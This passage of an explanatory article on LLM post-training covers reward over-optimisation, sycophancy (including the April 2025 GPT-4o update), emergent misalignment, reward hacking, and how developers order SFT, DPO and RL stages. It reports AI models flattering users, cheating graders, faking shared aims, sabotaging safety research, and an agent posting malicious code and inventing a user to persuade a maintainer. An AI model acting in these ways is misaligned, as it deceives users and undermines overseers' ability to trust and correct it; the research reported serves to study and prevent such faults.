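| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

In the bottom row, the policy is no better than when it started, even though its proxy score has kept climbing.

Random errors in the reward model explain part of the gap between the two scores. If quality and error vary equally among responses, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average in quality. Such errors shrink the gain but can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because training leads the policy to produce responses unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may still give longer answers higher scores when they are already far too long.

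Politeness can cause the same problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed.

Other ways of optimising for preferences have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they picked the best of n responses, and a formula fitted on values of n up to 1,000 correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods. Adding a correction for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies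 of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its new formula, which accounts for the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

### Defences against over-optimisation

The KL penalty is the usual defence, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked only like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Stopping early requires knowing when quality has peaked, which the proxy score cannot show. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends checking the model with separate human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

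A better reward model delays the peak. Larger proxies had a lower β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Four passes through the same data were no better than one, but one pass through four times as much data helped substantially.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. In the example above, moving a distance of 8 in one round gives a gold score of 1.35, but two rounds of 4, each with a new reward model, give 3.56. This calculation assumes that distances add up and every round works as well as the first. Gao and colleagues expected the calculation to break down if the rounds became too short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later work in which retraining slowed over-optimisation, but each round brought a smaller gain.

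Another option is to score each response with several reward models, so that exploiting one model's error is not enough to earn a high reward. Work cited in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that this reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors.

None of these defences corrects the judgements when human raters prefer the wrong response. That problem could not arise in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the gold labels were right by definition.

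### When agreement earns a higher score

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to have written it. They also often apologised and changed a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

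To find out whether human preferences were responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, using 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted which response raters chose, although raters also favoured truthful responses.

The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive response that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the response that agreed, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose agreement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers deliberately made the test difficult by selecting each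 agreeing response as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and during that stage it became more likely to give biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes. Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably also contributed to the sycophancy.

A larger analysis by Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the idea that raters generally prefer agreement. It separated warranted agreement from agreement with claims that called for correction. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where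 the user was right. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

The choice of raters and instructions matters a great deal. But even sensible judgements can mislead a model. If users are usually right in the training data, raters will often have good reason to reward agreement, and the model may learn to agree with users in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets to test this.

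The researchers tested whether written standards can produce the same effect. Claude Opus wrote grading rubrics for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO with an AI judge, small Llama models trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The gap was 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, and 20 random values shifted agreement in both directions.

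Some sycophancy also depends on the model's context. Putting a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without further training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

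OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, whose relative weights affect the result. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

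An invented example shows how an extra signal can reverse a ranking:

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Users' ratings | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total with weights of 90% and 10% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Total with weights of 50% and 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply scores higher once users' ratings make up more than 37.5% of the total. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

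The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had just started to reward, so it was poorly suited to exposing the fault. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well.

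OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the later account, it promised to add sycophancy tests, treat personality or honesty problems as grounds for delaying a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

### Flattery learned from examples

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model more sycophantic, without any reward. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot responses in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

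*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), in the version published in *Nature*, reports that the warmer models' error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When the user also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth is flat. The original model corrected the claim, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

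To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models were consistently more accurate than the warm ones. The warm and cold examples may have differed in more than tone, but these results make warmth the most likely cause of the warm models' extra errors.

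Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language in human writing often comes with a reluctance to contradict people, so a model that learns to write warmly also learns that reluctance. This would explain why merely asking a model to be warm had a similar, though smaller and less consistent, effect. It would also mean that developers cannot prevent the problem just by checking each example for errors.

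The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. So good scores on such tests, including the scores of Maiya and colleagues' trained characters, don't rule out this kind of harm.

### How bad examples in one area spread to others

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. The intent implied by the examples seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

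Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any one area made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

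Wang and colleagues found the same spread with reinforcement learning. When a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers in one area, the model became misaligned in others. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or another character. Because a single score carries so little information, the researchers suspect that training drew on something already in the model. They found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a toxic persona, in all the misaligned models. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

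A version of the model without safety training became much more misaligned than the normal version under reinforcement learning, but only about as misaligned under supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in on-policy training because it can only reinforce responses the model already gives.

Ordinary flawed data may be less dangerous than these experiments suggest. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, although synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did.

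Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), however, describes a study in which this remedy and two others only hid the problem. The models passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts resembling their original training data.

### Learning to cheat the grader

In the experiments above, researchers chose the bad behaviour, but reinforcement learning can also lead a model to cheat when the grader has a loophole. This is called reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after models learned to cheat on programming tasks, they also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

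Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the basic result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems to be wrong, so honest solutions might not pass, and the prompt hinted at ways to game the tests. In most runs, the model learned to cheat during 24 steps of GRPO, and by the end it cheated nearly every time.

The researchers then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model working as a trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Misconduct increased as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Fixing the loopholes prevented both the cheating and the rise in misconduct.

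Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to state in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but in other situations they behaved about as well as models that had not learned to cheat. Permission may keep a model from associating its cheating with bad character, much as the educational setting did for insecure code. The evidence is mixed, however, because another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

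The permission also had to be in the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as helpful to developers. Its answers then favored cheating, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. The views expressed in its answers did not reliably predict how later training would affect it.

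How far cheating spreads depends on the set-up. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real programming tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating learned in one puzzle carried over to other programming tests, though less often to harder ones.

### Which faults belong to which method

Over-optimisation comes from searching for high scores. It affects reinforcement learning, DPO and best-of-n selection, but not ordinary supervised fine-tuning, whose loss is lowest when the model matches its examples. Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to exploit a loophole nobody knew about or a judge's bias towards long answers, or to drift into odd language that the reward does not penalise.

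Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy everything in an example, including confidence the model has no basis for and habits that cause problems on other tasks. For instance, training on Ren and colleagues' correct mathematical solutions weakened a model's refusals. Developers can at least read the examples before training, but they may not notice a flaw in the reward until the policy has exploited it.

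Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can both lead to flattery and the spread of misconduct if the scores or examples used in training favour them. Replacing one method with the other would therefore not remove these problems.

### Can graders and tests keep up?

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, thinks these faults could become catastrophic. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He worries that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping, and that more capable models are learning to exploit the difference.

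Christiano described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to complete a task, then invented a user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. The agent used improper means, but the incident doesn't show which part of its training was responsible. Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

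The case for optimism is that developers have found a remedy for most of the faults they have identified. Larger reward models and new comparisons delay over-optimisation, closing loopholes stops cheating, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. Gao and colleagues also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Christiano accepts part of this argument. The interview summary in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, says he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

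The disagreement depends largely on whether graders and tests can improve as fast as the models they check. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that could. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said in another lecture that models can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour. Even without such awareness, the GPT-4o update and the warm models passed standard tests because those tests did not measure the fault.

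## How developers order and combine the stages

Most developers use both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and often go back to one after using the other. The order depends on what each method needs. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Supervised fine-tuning needs good responses to copy, and a model trained with reinforcement learning can supply them.

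### Why supervised fine-tuning usually comes first

Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the American company Reflection AI, is a recent example. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a short initial phase of supervised fine-tuning that taught the model the chat format, the syntax for calling tools and the habit of reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's skill at the tasks themselves.

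Format matters because a program can't run a malformed tool call. Suppose a task takes three tool calls, and the model formats each one correctly 10% of the time. If it solves the task 20% of the time when all three calls are formatted correctly, its overall success rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has a 0.3% chance of containing a success. If fine-tuning on a few thousand examples raises the formatting rate to 95%, the model succeeds in 17% of attempts, and 95% of groups contain at least one success to learn from.

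The fine-tuning examples also affect how quickly reinforcement learning improves a model. When Reflection trained Beam for conversation, successive versions of the supervised stage raised the model's implied win rate against a fixed opponent from about 24% to 37% before any reinforcement learning. The team then rewrote the reasoning in its examples of longer chats to be more concise and less formulaic. This left the score after fine-tuning unchanged, but the score then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe.

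DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped the supervised stage, but its base model had already been trained on a lot of worked reasoning. Many developers now deliberately include such text in mid-training, a late phase of next-token prediction on high-quality documents and reasoning examples. Lambert notes that mid-training overlaps strongly with supervised fine-tuning, and is unsure whether a base model with almost no reasoning ability still exists. A model that skips supervised fine-tuning in 2026 may therefore just have been trained on the same kind of examples earlier.

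### Why supervised fine-tuning often returns

Long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can leave a model excellent at those tasks but awkward at others, as happened with R1-Zero. The developer can sample many of the model's responses, discard the wrong and unreadable ones, add examples of ordinary conversation and writing, and fine-tune on the mixture. This fine-tuning takes little compute because the compute-intensive search for good solutions happened during reinforcement learning. Filtering also removes some faults that the reward didn't penalize, such as mixing languages, but the fine-tuned model will copy any that the filter misses.

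*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the sequence of training stages has grown since InstructGPT, which went through supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO once each.

| Model | Sequence after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | SFT, then several rounds of rejection sampling and PPO |
| Llama 3 (July 2024) | Six rounds, each with rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
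| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Starter SFT, reasoning RL, SFT on filtered samples, mixed RL |
| Olmo 3 (late 2025) | SFT, DPO, RLVR |

For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety so that it could score these conflicting goals separately. Each round began with rejection sampling, which trained the model on its own best responses, and continued with PPO.

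Meta trained Llama 3 in more stages but with simpler algorithms. In each round, it trained a reward model, used it for rejection sampling and finished with DPO. The best models from one round generated the responses for the next, which kept the data fairly up to date without the complexity of online reinforcement learning.

Tülu 3, an open recipe, used each stage for a different purpose. According to Lambert, who led the project, supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples taught the model to follow general instructions and gave it a foundation in mathematics and coding. Most of these examples came from other models, including GPT-4o. DPO on about a million preference pairs then made the model much chattier, which raised its scores on tests of general conversation, and also improved the skills from the first stage. A small RLVR stage came last.

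DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning the main stage. After training the model on the starter examples, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on checkable problems until scores levelled off. It then built a set of about 800,000 samples, keeping only the trained model's good responses. About three quarters of the samples were reasoning problems and the rest were general requests, so the second supervised stage, which used these samples, turned a specialised model into a general assistant. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with reward models for human preferences. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models followed much the same plan.

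Olmo 3 applied the Tülu 3 sequence to reasoning. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained separate branches from one base model, including Think, which reasons at length, and Instruct, which answers directly. According to Ai2, the 32-billion-parameter Think model came close to the best open-weight models of its size with about a sixth of the training tokens. A model can evidently reason well when DPO is kept between the other two stages, but this result doesn't show how much DPO contributed.

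### Training specialists and merging them

In 2026, several developers began training a set of specialist models instead of putting one model through every stage. Each specialist goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in one area, such as mathematics or coding. A single student model then learns from all of them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which works like ordinary on-policy distillation except that a different specialist scores the student's outputs on each kind of task.

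DeepSeek made this change between V3.2 and V4. For V3.2, in December 2025, it trained six specialist models, merged them by supervised fine-tuning on their responses, and finished with one mixed run of GRPO. For V4, in April 2026, it trained more than ten specialists and merged them by MOPD.

| Model | Date | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | January 2026 | About six |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | More than ten |
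| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June 2026 | More than ten |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Nine |

MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model whose developers documented the method. Lambert and Timbers estimated the figure of six, and according to Lambert's textbook, Xiaomi did not report a number. NVIDIA merged its specialists twice, using refreshed teachers the second time. Lambert says OpenAI's latest GPT models also use the method.

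Lambert and Timbers say developers made the change partly because training on mathematics, code and agent tasks in one run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. They add that separate teams can work on different specialists at the same time and retrain one without disturbing the rest.

Beam shows the merging step in detail. Reflection trained two experts, an agentic one for reasoning and long tasks and an alignment one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It then returned to the mid-trained model, from before either expert's training, and fine-tuned it on both experts' supervised examples and new responses from the finished experts. The resulting model came close to the experts but did not fully recover the skills of both. MOPD, which used only the experts' probabilities and no reward, closed most of the remaining gap.

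A routing rule decided which expert graded each response:

| Kind of task | Chance of the agentic expert | Chance of the alignment expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, code and search | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed tool-use tasks | 60% | 40% |
| Following instructions, long documents | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation, safety, matching confidence to knowledge | 0% | 100% |

Where both experts grade, the student learns a compromise. Suppose that at some point in a reply, the agentic expert gives a friendly opening a probability of 0.2 and a blunt one 0.8, while the alignment expert gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With a 50–50 split, the average KL divergence from the student to the experts is lowest when each of the student's probabilities is proportional to the geometric mean of the experts' values. These means are √(0.2 × 0.9) = 0.42 and √(0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. The student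 would therefore open in a friendly way 60% of the time, which matches neither expert. On a safety question, where only the alignment expert grades, it would do so 90% of the time.

Because Reflection trained the alignment expert separately, it could use a different kind of reward. A judge model compared each response with a fixed answer from another model on nine qualities, including correctness, focus and tone. In the first version, the score peaked early and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge. The company collected new human ratings every two weeks to recalibrate its judges, because raters' priorities changed during training. They cared most about thoroughness when the model was weak and gave more weight to focus as it improved. With the final recipe, Reflection's automatic test predicted that Beam would beat the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and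 human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

### Developers who keep to other sequences

Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, went through supervised fine-tuning and then three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour. The final model did most of its learning directly in these stages, and distillation across them helped it retain what it had learned earlier.

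Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, is closer to DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft ran three specialist rounds of reinforcement learning, merged the results by supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' written reasoning, and ended with another round of reinforcement learning. This last round trains the merged model on its own responses, using a reward, so the model isn't limited to matching the specialists.

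NVIDIA has also tried training one area after another in a method called Cascade RL. Lambert says in *Q&A 3* that the field has not accepted Cascade RL as the state of the art, and that its second version added on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab took the opposite approach for a model with 594 billion parameters, and its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's gains partly to "a large, unified RL run".

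Beam's results suggest that conflict between skills isn't inevitable either. For about a quarter of its main run, the agentic expert trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its software engineering scores held steady. When it then trained only on software engineering, its scores in the other subjects didn't fall. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had trained on any search tasks. The tasks in all these areas have checkable answers, though, and Reflection still trained conversation and safety separately. The case for specialists is stronger when areas need different rewards than when they only cover different subjects.

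### How much computing reinforcement learning takes

Lambert compares the two phases in GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they ran.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | More than 1.7 times |
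| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

The Inkling ratio is an estimate because Thinking Machines Lab gave the length of pretraining but not the number of processors. The ratio is high mainly because pretraining was short. Beam's reinforcement learning took about 16 times as many GPU-hours as Inkling's, even though Beam's ratio is lower.

GPU-hours also include time when a processor is waiting rather than calculating. Writing responses uses a processor's arithmetic units less fully than pretraining does, so reinforcement learning's share of the calculations is smaller than its share of the GPU-hours. Beam's pretraining ran at 21% of the processors' theoretical peak. If reinforcement learning ran at 7%, it needed only about 0.6 times as many calculations as pretraining, despite using 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. Comparisons between models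 are even less exact, because Beam's processors do far more work per hour than the older ones DeepSeek used.

GPU-hours don't measure all the computing used in training. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, the isolated computers in which the model practises, including those for tests and experiments. The sandboxes used up to 883,006 virtual processors at once, none of them GPUs.

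Long tasks take up much of the time. In Beam's run, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took over an hour. For one training step in five, at least one attempt had lasted more than six hours. Lambert shows a day's data from Microsoft AI in which the median attempt took 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 for mathematics and science, and 93 for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. Using language models as graders adds more time.

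### When the extra stage pays off

Reflection found that its scores kept rising as it did more reinforcement learning. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Beam solved 35% of tasks at its highest effort setting when the run was 79% complete, and 41% at the end. Beam also matched the supervised version's performance with fewer tokens, which offsets some of the compute used in training. But Reflection had filtered several million practice tasks down to nearly a million, so these results apply to training on well-chosen tasks.

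Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the role of difficulty directly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They controlled everything the model saw in each stage. The newsletter article *The RL Training Recipe* describes the design. A model with 100 million parameters learned from synthetic mathematics problems, whose difficulty was the number of arithmetic operations they required. The researchers sorted the problems into three groups:

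- **Familiar:** as hard as those in pretraining.
- **Edge:** slightly harder, but the base model still solved some of them within 128 attempts.
- **Hard:** far beyond pretraining, with almost no successes.

On familiar problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, so the model became more reliable without solving any new problems. According to the summary *Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL Interplay*, pass@128 improved only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

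This helps reconcile the studies that found new abilities after reinforcement learning with those that found none, since they may have used problems of different difficulty relative to their models. However, the model was small and the task artificial, and real problems are harder to sort by difficulty because even a short one may depend on a fact the model never learned. The researchers also found that scoring the steps of a solution as well as the answer reduced reward hacking.

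### What to check for a particular task

The success rate is the easiest to measure. A developer can sample 16 responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and count the correct ones. The table shows how often a group of 16 responses would contain both a success and a failure, the mix that GRPO requires.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include both | What to try first |
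|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | Supervised examples or easier versions |
| 1% | 15% | Easier versions or more attempts |
| 10% to 90% | 81% or more | Reinforcement learning |
| 99% | 15% | Harder tasks |

Developers should check the model's success rate on each prompt separately. An average of 10% could mean that the model solves every problem one time in ten, which is ideal, or that it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case it would learn nothing. When easier versions of the problems are needed, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in all the available ones instead of searching for the perfect difficulty.

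Developers need to test the grader before they use it to train a model. Reflection required the reference solution to each of its command-line tasks to pass five times out of five, and a script that did nothing to fail five times out of five. It then had an agent try to earn full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution, and removed every task where the agent succeeded. The company also dropped tasks that a strong model never solved, because repeated failure often meant missing instructions or a broken environment. Some of those tasks were probably sound but hard, so this rule gives up some useful training tasks to make the reward more reliable.

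Developers need to take the same care when a reward has several parts. Reflection penalised long responses, and its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained this way naively "will just learn to not solve the task". For example, if a correct answer adds 1 point and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.1, a correct solution of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, while giving up immediately scores about 0.

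When a better model's responses are available, supervised fine-tuning or distillation will often match reinforcement learning with less compute, as distillation did in the Qwen team's comparison. Lambert regards supervised fine-tuning as the efficient foundation and thinks a team can build a great model mostly with it. He thinks reinforcement learning adds most on harder problems and in adapting a model to the software it will run in. Reinforcement learning is also the main option when no teacher is good enough to copy, or when the model has to keep its other skills and the developer has no fresh, checked responses for fine-tuning.

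A higher pass@1 is worth pursuing if people will see only one answer, but perhaps not if a program will check a hundred attempts and keep any that works.

Finally, the developer can use the length of an attempt to estimate how much running time the training will need. At Microsoft AI's median times, 16 attempts at one instruction-following prompt take about half an hour of running time, while 16 attempts at one software engineering task take about 25 hours. A modest gain may justify the half hour, but it may justify the 25 hours only if many people will use the result.
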